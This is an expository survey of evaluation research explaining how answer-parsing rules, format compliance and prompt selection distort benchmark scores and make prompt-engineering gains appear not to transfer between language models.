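# Why prompt-engineering gains often fail to transfer between language models, and how output-parsing failures distort the comparison

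## What a benchmark score measures: the model, the prompt and the parser

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly. The prompt is the text the model receives, made up of the question and any wording around it. Prompt engineering means changing that wording to get better results. Adding one sentence sometimes raises a model's score by tens of points, but often the same sentence doesn't change a different model's score, or lowers it.

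There are two main explanations for why adding a sentence to a prompt might raise one model's score but not another's, and both can be true at once. The models may respond differently to the same instruction. Or the sentence may change only how the first model formats its answers, so that the scoring program can now find them, while the second model already formatted them that way. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the prompt and the parser, as well as the model, affect the score.

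### One question, from template to score

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) follows a single question from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of grade-school science questions. Anna runs 100 metres, and the task is to pick her average speed from four options. The correct option is B, 5 m/s.

The question first goes into a prompt template, the wording and layout that every question in the test shares. Lyu's template asked the model to reason step by step and then put a single letter inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around an answer. The model then generates text. Lyu ran Qwen2.5-7B and a successor that other researchers had made by training that model further on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s.", while the successor ended with "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`."

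The parser then finds the final answer in each model's output. One of the parsers Lyu took from public code reads only the text inside `\boxed{}`, so it finds B in the successor's output and nothing in Qwen2.5-7B's. The last step compares the result with the answer key, which is also B. The successor gets 1, and Qwen2.5-7B gets 0 even though it also chose B. The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros over all the questions.

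A parse failure is an output in which the parser finds no usable answer. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) defines the parser as a function that maps each output either to one of the allowed answers or to ⊥, a symbol for "no answer found". If *m* of *n* outputs map to ⊥, the parse failure rate is *m*/*n*. This rate is specific to the combination of model, prompt and parser.

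Format compliance means writing the answer in the form that the prompt or the parser requires. A parser can sometimes read an answer that doesn't comply. Qwen2.5-7B did not put its answer in a box as requested, but a parser that also accepts a letter after "the correct answer is" would have read its output.

In ordinary evaluation software, the parser is a few lines of configuration. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source tool for running benchmarks, passes raw responses through a "filter" before scoring them. Its *Filters* page gives the example of a pattern that extracts the number after the words "The answer is". One task can have several filters, each producing its own row of results from the same outputs. According to the *Scoring & Metrics* page, the tool then scores each filtered response against the reference and averages the scores. Editing a pattern can therefore change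 the benchmark score without any change to the model.

### Likelihoods or generated text

Some evaluations do without a parser. If the question is multiple choice, the evaluator can ignore what the model would write and ask which option it finds most probable. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines the method: given a prompt *x* and answer strings *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, compute log P(*a*ᵢ | *x*) for each and take the largest. For a string of several tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, this is a sum:

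log P(*a* | *x*) = log p(*t*₁ | *x*) + log p(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + …

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so adding them up tends to give longer options lower scores. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens in the option.

Comparing the likelihoods of the answer options cannot cause a parse failure, because one option always scores highest, but the model might never have written any of them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the correct letter is more probable than the other three, but the most probable next token is the word "Zygote". The model gets the point if it is scored by likelihood, but not if it is scored on the text it generates.

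The choice of strings also affects the score. In 2023 Hugging Face ran three implementations of MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, on the same set of models. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 with the original code, which compares the probabilities of the four letters, and 0.637 with Stanford's HELM, which reads the letter the model generates. It scored 0.488 with the version of the Harness then in use, which compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Falcon-40B scored 0.558, 0.571 and 0.527 in the same order, so it trailed LLaMA-65B under the first two and led under the third. The prompts also differed slightly (the Harness added the word "Choices" and left out the line naming the subject), so the method of reading the answer may not account for the whole gap.

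Likelihoods have become less practical as models have changed. They do not suit models that reason at length before answering, and companies often do not release the probabilities for closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore used likelihoods for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones, so its comparison between the two groups mixes two ways of reading answers. The Harness still uses likelihoods for MMLU by default. But when Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and similar systems, 13 of the 17 relevant multiple-choice results came from generated text, one came from likelihoods, and three were reported without a method.

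The methods can return different answers for the same response. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model rambles about the climate of deserts and concludes that "the most probable answer may be C". A human reader takes this as C, and so does xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to extract answers. Fixed text patterns find no answer, and the likelihood method returns A.

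### Strict and lenient parsers

Even parsers that work by fixed patterns differ in strictness. GSM8K is a benchmark of arithmetic word problems whose reference solutions end with four hash signs and a number. A strict parser accepts only that form. A common lenient parser takes the last number in the output. The table shows the result of each parser on three endings, the first two from *vSkipper* (2026) and the third from *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026).

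| End of the output | Strict parser reads | Last-number parser reads |
|---|---|---|
| `#### 594`, then `Confidence: 95%` on a new line | 594 | 95 |
| `#### $21` | nothing | 21 |
| `Answer: 6` | nothing | 6 |

A dollar sign is enough to make the strict parser fail. The lenient parser's errors are harder to notice because it returns a wrong number, which leaves the parse failure rate at zero. A low parse failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a parser reads answers correctly. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that a last-number rule can pick up an intermediate result and override an answer that the strict parser had read correctly.

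One remedy is to use both a strict and a lenient parser. *vSkipper* uses the strict parser's answer if there is one and the lenient parser's answer otherwise. *PetriBench* (2026) looks for the words "Final Answer:" and, if they are missing, takes the last standalone value of the right type. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) bases the score on strict parsing and uses a lenient parser only to work out why an output failed.

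### How outputs become unreadable

Many benchmarks and most software pipelines ask for JSON, a text format in which each value has a named key, as in `{"answer": 3}`. This adds some new ways to fail. The common parse failures look like this:

- A code fence around JSON: the object is fine, but three backticks and the word "json" come before it, and a plain JSON reader rejects the whole text.
- A wrong key name: `{"result": 3}`, where the parser looks up "answer".
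- An answer in prose instead of a box: "The correct answer is B", where the parser reads only `\boxed{}`.
- The placeholder copied back: the literal text `[city]`, where the prompt used that slot to show where the name of a city should go.
- An output cut off by the token limit: `{"reasoning": "First add the two`, and then nothing.

Some parsing failures are specific to particular models. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a short, sensible prompt asking for a JSON object with two keys. It put a code fence around every one of its 1,319 answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a different problem on harder mathematics. Its prompt suggested using LaTeX notation, which contains many backslashes, and a stray backslash makes JSON invalid.

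Removing a visible formatting error does not always make a response valid. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, collected 1,126 responses that had failed an automatic check against a required JSON structure, and 681 of them began with a code fence. With the fence removed, only 48.0% of those 681 passed. Nearly all the rest had text fields that were too long, a problem that was missing from the original error message. This check was stricter than most benchmark parsers, which only need to find the answer, so the percentage will not apply directly to them.

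Truncation can also be hard to identify. *templar* (2026), a project on templates for radiology reports, found that 115 of 409 outputs failed strict parsing, most of them because the text had broken off early. The parser's error messages did not reliably indicate the cause. A copied placeholder may not register as a failure at all, because `{"answer": "answer"}` is valid JSON. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used a special rule to exclude such replies, which otherwise count as readable but wrong.

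### Splitting the score in two

Suppose an unreadable output counts as wrong. Let *r* be the share of outputs that the parser can read, so that the parse failure rate is 1 − *r*, and let *a* be the accuracy among the readable ones. Then the score is

*s* = *r* × *a*.

The identity holds only if parse failures count as incorrect, and benchmarks differ on this. *PetriBench* counts them as incorrect. So does *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, because a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by declining to answer hard questions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unreadable responses, so it reports *a* rather than *s*. Excluding them makes little difference there because 99.9% of the responses were readable, but it would make a large difference at *r* = 0.40.

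Now change the prompt, and write *r*′, *a*′ and *s*′ for the new values. The change in score is *r*′*a*′ − *ra*. Adding and subtracting *r*′*a* gives

*s*′ − *s* = *a*(*r*′ − *r*) + *r*′(*a*′ − *a*).

The first term is what the score gains because more outputs are readable, at the old accuracy. The second is what it gains because accuracy among readable outputs has changed. (Adding and subtracting *ra*′ instead would divide the total slightly differently. The two versions agree whenever *r* or *a* stays put.)

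In an invented example, models A and B both have *a* = 0.80. Someone then adds a sentence to the prompt that specifies exactly how to write the final answer.

| | *r* before | *r* after | *a* throughout | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 32.0% | 78.4% |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

A gains 46.4 points and B gains nothing, although neither model answers any better than before. A's whole gain comes from the first term, 0.80 × (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.464, where B had almost nothing left to gain. Anyone looking only at the scores would conclude that the sentence is a powerful prompt for A and that its benefit fails to transfer to B. Before the change, they might also have concluded that B was more than twice as good as A. The numbers are made up, but cases of this general kind occur. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), light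 clean-up of the answers alone raised some frontier models' scores by about 14 points.

The same arithmetic works for any two sets of outputs, including those of two different models. In a small pilot, Lyu gave 100 questions to Llama-3.1-8B and to a successor with further training. The parser could read 80 of the first model's outputs, of which 73.8% were correct, and 53 of the successor's, of which 75.5% were correct. Overall, the successor scored 19 points lower. Having fewer readable outputs lowered its score by about 20 points, and higher accuracy among them raised it by about one.

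Although *a* leaves out formatting failures, it often misstates the model's real ability, because the readable outputs are not a random sample. Hard questions may lead to long reasoning that runs into the token limit, in which case the readable outputs are disproportionately from easy questions and *a* is too high. In another invented example, 40 of 100 outputs are readable and 36 of those are right, while 30 of the 60 unreadable ones are also right. If a new prompt makes all 100 readable without changing any answers, the score rises from 36% to 66%, but *a* falls from 0.90 to 0.66 and the second term of the formula is minus 24 points.

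The bias can go in either direction, even within one experiment. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) asked for a small JSON object labelling a claim true or false, and for one model the strict parser rejected 58.3% of 6,175 outputs. A relaxed parser that accepted the object anywhere in the response rejected 1.9%. Accuracy among readable outputs rose from 85.68% to 90.17%, so the rejected answers had been more accurate overall than the accepted ones. But for true claims that stayed true after the test altered them, accuracy fell from 79.05% to 71.50%, because the strict parser had rejected a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

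*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports accuracy both with invalid outputs excluded and with them counted as failures. The two figures are close when nearly every output is readable. For a model like A before the prompt change, they would be 80% and 32%. The true accuracy could be higher than either figure, since A would have answered 92% of the questions correctly if every unreadable answer happened to be right.

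## How often a prompt that helps one model helps another

A prompt transfers if it improves the performance of both the model it was written for (the source model) and another model (the target model). Researchers have doubted for some years that prompts transfer reliably. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied small details of layout, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that how well a layout worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) found that the best templates did not carry over between models, even within the same family. The 2025 paper on PromptBridge, a method for adapting a prompt to a new model, named the problem "model drifting".

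In newer experiments, researchers tune a prompt on one model, run it unchanged on many others, and count how often the scores go up.

### Forty-nine transfers on chess puzzles

Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for the prompt that gives a model its highest score on training examples. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight models, using 559 puzzles from the chess website Lichess for the search and another 559 for testing. For each position, the model receives the board as a line of text, the side to move and a list of the legal moves, and must return one move in JSON. Each puzzle requires one to five moves, and the model must match the reference solution on all of them. A reply that the parser cannot read counts as wrong.

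Every model started with the same instruction: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Some optimisers rewrite this instruction, some add solved puzzles as examples, and some do both. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is better at these puzzles than any of the eight models, proposed the rewrites for all eight. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each model solved with the starting prompt and with its best optimiser, averaged over three runs.

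| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.90 | 32.74 | +0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.48 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 | +7.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | +1.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | +1.97 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 | +0.06 |

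With the starting prompt, Flash Lite scored more than five points below Luna and Muse Spark, but it beat both after optimisation, so tuning the prompt for each model changes the order of the top three. No optimiser found a better prompt for Luna than the one-sentence starting prompt, and an optimiser that only adds solved examples cut Luna's score to 23.20%. Across the study, 21 of 141 optimisation runs returned the starting prompt.

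The researchers then took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it, unchanged, to each of the other seven. Luna received prompts but did not supply one, because its best prompt was the starting one. The receiving model improved in 31 of the 49 pairs, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two.

Jev 1.13's prompt helped all seven other models, even though Jev was the second-weakest model in the study. Jev is an unusual system that picks an option from the list of legal moves instead of writing text. Without its prompt, the tally would fall to 24 improvements and 16 declines. Flash Lite's prompt gave its own model the largest gain of all but lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

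Most of the changes are also small. The smallest improvement from Jev's prompt was 0.18 points, equivalent to one puzzle out of 559. The largest was 3.10 points, or about 17 puzzles, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That raised DeepSeek's score to 17.59%, higher than any of the six optimisers reached when run on DeepSeek directly.

It is hard to tell from the significance tests how many of the 31 improvements are real. Lesort and colleagues compared averages of three runs each using Welch's test, which doesn't assume that the two sets of runs are equally variable. They called a gain significant if p was below 0.05, without adjusting for the number of tests. When models used their own tuned prompts, the prompt had changed in 43 combinations of model and optimiser. If none of those changes had any effect, about two of the 43 would still pass by chance. Fourteen passed, so most of those 14 gains are probably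 more than noise.

The transfer results deserve more caution. Four target models (Qwen, Jev, Haiku and DeepSeek) had at least one significant gain from another model's prompt. But Haiku gave identical outputs in every run, so the researchers marked any improvement for it as significant, however small. They also tested only for improvements, so the 16 declines may be noise.

All of these tests are also limited because they compare repeated runs on the same 559 puzzles. They can show that a gain would probably recur on those puzzles, but not that it would appear on new ones. For a model that solves 14.49% of puzzles, the standard error from drawing a different 559 is about 1.5 percentage points, though part of this cancels when both prompts are tested on the same puzzles. A gain of half a point could pass the test and still disappear on a new set.

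### Smaller and more partial transfer on other tasks

On a language task, prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points across 400 questions. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used the hardest part of ANLI, a benchmark in which the model reads a passage and decides whether it supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. They tuned a prompt for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families with GEPA, one of the six optimisers from the chess study, then ran each prompt on the other ten models.

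The borrowed prompts changed few answers. On average, the target model gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the questions. About 38 of 400 answers changed, with a net loss of five or six correct ones. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 0.5B, by far the smallest model, which kept only 54.0% of its answers when given the prompt tuned for Llama 4 Maverick.

Parse failures can't explain this result, because Chlenski and colleagues scored the three labels by likelihood. (Some APIs return only the 19 most probable tokens, so the researchers had to fill in a value when a label was missing, but the label a model favours is rarely the missing one.)

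The same experiment also measured more directly whether two models react alike. The researchers took ten varied prompts from a search aimed at GPT-4.1 and gave them to all eleven models. For each question, they measured how far the new prompt moved the model's log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. When they correlated these shifts between pairs of models, the average *r*² was 0.092, so the shifts in one model account for about 9% of the variation in another's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave very similar answers under these prompts, with an *r*² of 0.840 for the log-odds themselves, but their shifts were only weakly correlated, with an *r*² of 0.095.

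An earlier study found more transfer, though the gains were smaller on the other models than on the original one. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced an optimiser called GRACE and used it to tune prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five difficult reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's average accuracy rose from 77.45% to 94.13%. With the same prompts, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 77.93% to 85.17%, and GPT-4.1 from 74.31% to 80.21%.

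The researchers also ran GRACE on GPT-4.1 directly, so for that model one can compare a borrowed prompt with a tuned one:

| Task | GPT-4.1, starting prompt | With DeepSeek's prompt | With its own tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.00 | 52.00 | 94.50 |
| Translation errors | 72.86 | 80.71 | 85.00 |
| Sarcasm ("snarks") | 93.68 | 93.68 | 95.79 |
| Movie recommendation | 75.00 | 92.14 | 97.14 |
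| Epistemic reasoning | 87.00 | 82.50 | 96.50 |
| Average | 74.31 | 80.21 | 93.79 |

The borrowed prompts gave GPT-4.1 about 6 of the 19 available points. More than half of that gain came from movie recommendation, and its epistemic reasoning score fell. Movie recommendation also accounted for about two thirds of Llama's average improvement, rising from 69.29% to 92.86%. So one of the five prompts transferred very well to both models, and the other four had mixed results.

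### Prompts that work well on other models

Two studies give a more favourable picture. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested how much of a prompt they could delete before a model's output changed, and whether the remainder still worked on other models. Their prompt included a 1,749-character worked example of turning requests for Python functions into logical formulas. A program deleted pieces of the example, keeping a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test cases. On average, it could remove 65.3% of the characters. They did this for six models and ran each shortened prompt on the other five, ten times per pair.

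At temperature 0, where the model picks its most probable token at each step, 22 of the 30 pairs produced output in the expected form, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. At temperature 0.5, which adds some randomness, 28 pairs did, averaging 75.1%. Alfageeh and colleagues describe transfer as the common case, but these averages exclude the pairs with no readable output. Counting those pairs as zero lowers the averages to about 57% and 70%.

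This is also an easier test than the others, because the shortened prompt only has to preserve an output that the full prompt already produced, not raise a model's score. There were only two test cases. Still, the result shows that the content one model needs is often enough for another.

The best evidence for transfer comes from *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026). In its method, a model sees three example questions from a task, without the answers. The model writes a strategy for each question, then combines the strategies into one general instruction. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* tests instructions written by one model on another across 23 reasoning tasks, and compares the scores with a baseline in which the model saw only a short phrase describing the task and reasoned step by step.

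Instructions from the strongest model in each family improved models from the other families, and some worked better than the target model's own. GPT-4o gained 3.53 points from its own instructions, 4.63 from Mistral Large 2's and 5.62 from Gemini 2.0 Pro's. The difference was larger for Mistral Small 2, which gained 0.18 points from its own instructions and 8.47 from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's.

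Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, wrote weaker instructions that sometimes lowered other models' scores. Flash Thinking's instructions helped most models but lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a member of its own family, which had gained about five points from instructions it wrote itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that Flash Thinking's instructions had too many steps for Flash Lite to follow. Instructions therefore don't always transfer within a model family, and Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin found the same for templates.

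### What separates the cases

The most likely explanation for much of the difference is how the prompts were produced. An optimiser tries many prompts on one model and keeps the one that scores best. GRACE tries up to 80, and the methods that Shi and colleagues compared it with try about 300. The chosen prompt is usually good, but it also happens to suit that model and those questions, and there is no reason to expect that part of its advantage to carry over. Small samples, such as the batches of 20 questions that GEPA used in the ANLI experiment, make this worse.

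The reported results probably exaggerate the gap further. In the chess study, the researchers chose each source model's prompt by its score on the test puzzles, and Shi and colleagues ran several of the best prompts on the test questions and reported the highest result. Both choices inflate the source model's gain more than other models' gains. In the Strategy-Induct study, a model wrote one instruction per task without seeing any scores. Without selection by score, it is less surprising that the model had no special advantage in using its own instructions.

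One might expect advice about the task to transfer between models and reminders about the output format not to, because good chess advice should help any model, while a reminder to return JSON helps only a model that forgets. Jev's prompt, which helped all seven other models, fits this expectation. Jev chooses from a fixed list and cannot produce an unreadable answer, so a prompt could raise its score only by getting it to choose better moves.

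The prompt chosen for Flash Lite harmed five other models, even though the prompts from Flash Lite's best optimiser contained no extra formatting instructions. By length, those prompts were about 78% solved examples and 22% chess advice. The examples may be the problem, because they show a position followed immediately by a move, whereas Luna and Muse Spark normally write more than a thousand tokens before they answer. Examples without reasoning could encourage such models to skip the reasoning, which would also explain Luna's fall to 23.20%. This is only a guess, because Lesort and colleagues did not test it.

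The shortened prompts show that tuning a prompt to one model can hurt transfer by removing format cues that other models need, as well as by adding text. At temperature 0, the program cut the example for Qwen 2.5 32B to about 63 tokens. Qwen still produced the right formulas, but none of the other five models produced readable output. At temperature 0.5, the program left about 97 tokens, and all five could use the result, with an average accuracy of 93.4%. Llama 3.3 70B had the shortest prompt at temperature 0, about 29 tokens, and other models averaged under 50% with it.

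The evidence on whether prompts transfer better from weak models or strong ones seems contradictory. Lesort and colleagues cite *RLPrompt* (2022), which used reinforcement learning to find prompts. Its prompts from small models worked on larger ones, but those from larger models hurt performance on smaller ones. Jev's prompt also helped stronger models, which looks like the same pattern. But in the Strategy-Induct study, the prompts that transferred poorly came from weak models.

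Part of the conflict can be explained by who wrote the prompt. In the chess study, a strong model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed the instructions, and a weak model like Jev only determined which of them were kept. In the Strategy-Induct study, the weak model had to write the instructions itself. Authorship doesn't explain the whole conflict, however, because in the study of shortened prompts a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was a better source at temperature 0 than a Qwen model eight times its size.

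Room to improve is the simplest factor, and it does explain some of the pattern. On the sarcasm task, GPT-4.1 already scored 93.68% and gained nothing from the borrowed prompt. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's instructions added 7.88 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.33 for the 70B version and 3.95 for the 405B version, and they conclude that smaller models benefit more from detailed prompts. But the smaller models also had more errors to fix:

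| Llama 3.1 model | Score before | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 62.03 | 7.88 | 21% |
| 70B | 82.09 | 5.33 | 30% |
| 405B | 85.04 | 3.95 | 26% |

Measured this way, the smallest model benefited least. It gained more points because it started lower.

However, a model with room to improve does not always gain much from a new prompt. On geometric shapes, GPT-4.1's own tuned prompt raised its score by more than 50 points, to 94.50%, but DeepSeek's prompt raised it by only nine. GPT-4o Mini failed 94% of the chess puzzles, and no optimiser raised its average by more than a tenth of a point.

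### Why an average gain leaves the cause open

Except in the ANLI experiment, which had no parser, any of these gains could come from better answers, more readable ones or both.

In the chess study, some of the optimisers receive feedback that separates parsing errors, illegal moves and legal but wrong moves. The search can therefore select a prompt for reducing any of the three. With the starting prompt, the models that write text gave illegal moves between 0.5% and 9.0% of the time, even though they were given the list of legal moves. Lesort and colleagues note that bad formatting can cause illegal moves, and that better formatting instructions might be enough to improve some models. For the 31 gains that transferred, they do not separate the effect of better moves from the effect of more readable ones.

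The Strategy-Induct study contains a more extreme case. Chen and colleagues tested an existing method that tells the model to identify a strategy before it reasons. One task was to decode words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Compared with the baseline, this prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.52% to 75.20%, and that of o3-mini, a reasoning model, from 97.44% to 31.20% at medium effort.

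That prompt lowered one model's score slightly and another's drastically, but Chen and colleagues attribute o3-mini's losses to incorrect formatting. If they are right, o3-mini may still have decoded most of the words correctly while the parser marked them wrong. The size of the drop can't show whether this happened. Testing it would require rescoring the same outputs with a more lenient parser, or adding a control prompt that specifies the output format and gives no other help.

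## The case that prompt gains mostly repair unreadable answers

Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K with its original prompt and about 87% with rewritten ones, although its arithmetic had not improved. The original prompt, from Galeone and colleagues, led the model to put a code fence around every answer, so none of its outputs were valid JSON. The researchers then used an automatic optimiser, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rewrite the prompt based on failed outputs. The important addition was a rule to output only a raw JSON object, with no code block around it. That rule raised the score to about 80% on a separate set of 100 validation questions. The prompts chosen after five separate searches averaged 87.4% on the test questions.

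A fallback parser that could read past the fence found that 88.4% of Gemma's original answers were correct. The new prompts raised the score by 87 points, to roughly the share Gemma had already been answering correctly.

This suggests a simple explanation of why prompts often fail to transfer, which is that a prompt helps only models that were failing the format. The strongest version of this view is that most large gains from prompting come from fixing the format, and that advice about the task adds little. The other models in the same experiment fit this explanation well. With the original prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.3%, Llama 3.1 8B 44.4% and GPT-4o 0%. GPT-4o fenced its answers, as Gemma did, and 95.7% of the fenced answers were correct. After a separate prompt search for each model, all four scored between 84% and 96%, and Qwen went from leading Gemma by 74 points to trailing it by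 less than two.

One gain in the study is harder to classify. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Llama's LaTeX backslashes were breaking the JSON, so the optimiser switched it to plain notation such as "3/4". Valid outputs rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and the score from 8.5% to 39.0%. Under the formula from the first section, about 5 of those 30 points come from more outputs being valid, and the other 25 from higher accuracy among the valid ones, which went from about 18% to 50%.

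That could still be a formatting effect. In JSON, the `\f` at the start of `\frac` is the code for a page break, so a fraction written in LaTeX can pass the validity check and reach the grader garbled. Galeone and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Function calls and their key names

If prompt gains mostly repair unreadable answers, a format-only prompt, which states the required output form but gives no help with the task, should be able to reproduce them. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) ran this test in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, using 300 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In function calling, a model receives a list of functions and must return JSON that names one and supplies its inputs. The researchers wanted to know why scores sometimes rise when the prompt includes a "skill", a block of advice that GPT-4o had distilled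 from another model's successful outputs.

Suppose a question requires the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 (the numbers here are made up). The benchmark expects this:

`{"name": "math.gcd", "arguments": {"num1": 12, "num2": 18}}`

A model might instead write this:

`{"function_name": "math.gcd", "parameters": {"num1": 12, "num2": 18}}`

The second output has the right function and the right inputs, but strict scoring marks it wrong because its keys have different names. Canonicalised scoring renames `function` and `function_name` to `name`, and `parameters` and `params` to `arguments`, before making the same comparison. The second output then becomes identical to the first and counts as correct. An output with a wrong function, a missing input or no function name still counts as wrong.

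The format-only prompt specified an object with exactly two top-level keys, `name` and `arguments`, and included an empty example. The table shows how much this prompt and the full skill each changed the strict score. The full skill came from outputs of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Model | Outputs already using `name` | Score with no added prompt | Change with full skill | Change with format-only prompt |
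|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 38.3 | −16.0 | +31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 22.3 | +1.0 | +65.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16% | 26.7 | +1.7 | +37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 45.3 | +16.7 | +17.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 58.0 | +11.3 | +21.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63% | 51.3 | −28.7 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 77.7 | −11.3 | −8.0 |

The models that rarely used the expected key gained the most from the format-only prompt. Across these seven models, the correlation between the second column and the last is about −0.9. The format-only prompt also did better than the full skill on all seven, and on Qwen3-14B, which gained 15.0 points from the format-only prompt and lost 11.7 with the skill.

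Looking only at strict scores, one would conclude that a short instruction is worth 65 points to Llama-3.1-70B and does not transfer to Qwen3-32B. But when the scorer accepted the alternative key names both before and after the change, Llama's gain fell to 5.7 points. About 59 of the 65 points came from the name of a key. (Some questions are correct only if the model makes no call, which probably explains how Llama scored 22.3% while almost never using the right key.)

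Formatting explains a smaller share of Qwen3-8B's gain, which fell from 21.3 to 11.7 points under canonicalised scoring, so more than half of it remained. Some of the remainder is probably due to formatting too. On a question about compound interest, Qwen3-8B returned the right inputs with no function name, which canonicalised scoring still counts as wrong, and the format-only prompt fixed it. The researchers don't report how many of the 11.7 points come from such cases.

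They also tested a 14-word prompt that asked the model to use the key "name" for the function. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15.0 points and Qwen3-14B's by 12.7. When they changed "name" to "function", the same two models lost 39.7 and 48.3 points. Neither version seems likely to affect a model's ability to pick a function, so this is strong evidence that the key name alone can move strict scores by tens of points. Oddly, Qwen3-1.7B lost 15.0 points even when the prompt named the correct key.

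### What a format-only prompt can show

If a format-only prompt produces the same gain as a full prompt, format instructions are enough to produce that gain. This does not show that the advice in the full prompt did nothing, since the two prompts could produce the gain in different ways. Chen, Chen and Kong make this point themselves and call the format-only prompt a "sufficiency control".

The researchers also tested a version of the skill with the key names, braces and examples removed, leaving only advice on how to choose and build a call. Qwen3-8B still gained 10.3 points from it, almost as much as the 11.3 from the full skill. The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit the repair view even less well. It gained 2.7 points from the format-only prompt, 16.7 from the advice alone and 17.7 from the full skill. The gain from the full skill did not shrink under canonicalised scoring. However, the advice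 may not have been reliably useful. When the researchers extracted new skills from six other sets of examples, Qwen3-1.7B lost points with five and gained only 4.0 with the sixth.

The study's clearest result comes from a smaller test using 300 questions from Spider, a benchmark in which a model translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The strict score counts only outputs that contain nothing but SQL. For the lenient score, the researchers first remove any surrounding text.

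| Prompt | Qwen3-8B, strict | Qwen3-8B, lenient | Qwen3-14B, strict | Qwen3-14B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 5.0 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 70.3 |
| Format-only | 64.7 | 64.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Advice only | 2.0 | 66.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Full skill | 67.0 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

The format-only prompt raises the smaller model's strict score by 60 points and the larger model's by 27. On the lenient score, no prompt changes either model's result by more than two points. In this case, the repair of unreadable answers explains both the gains and the difference between the models.

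API-Bank, another function-calling benchmark, gives the opposite result. It expects calls in square brackets instead of JSON. A reminder of that format barely changed the scores, which went from 51.3% to 52.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.2% to 48.2% for Qwen3-14B. General instructions on how to make function calls raised both models to about 70%, a gain of nearly 20 points that the format reminder did not reproduce. The extracted skill did equally well, so the researchers conclude that it contained nothing special.

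API-Bank also shows that the effect of a format instruction depends heavily on the parser. Asking for the Berkeley benchmark's JSON format cut the average API-Bank score from 50.2% to 7.5%. After a program converted the JSON back to brackets, the score was 51.0%. A nearly identical instruction had raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on the Berkeley benchmark by 65 points.

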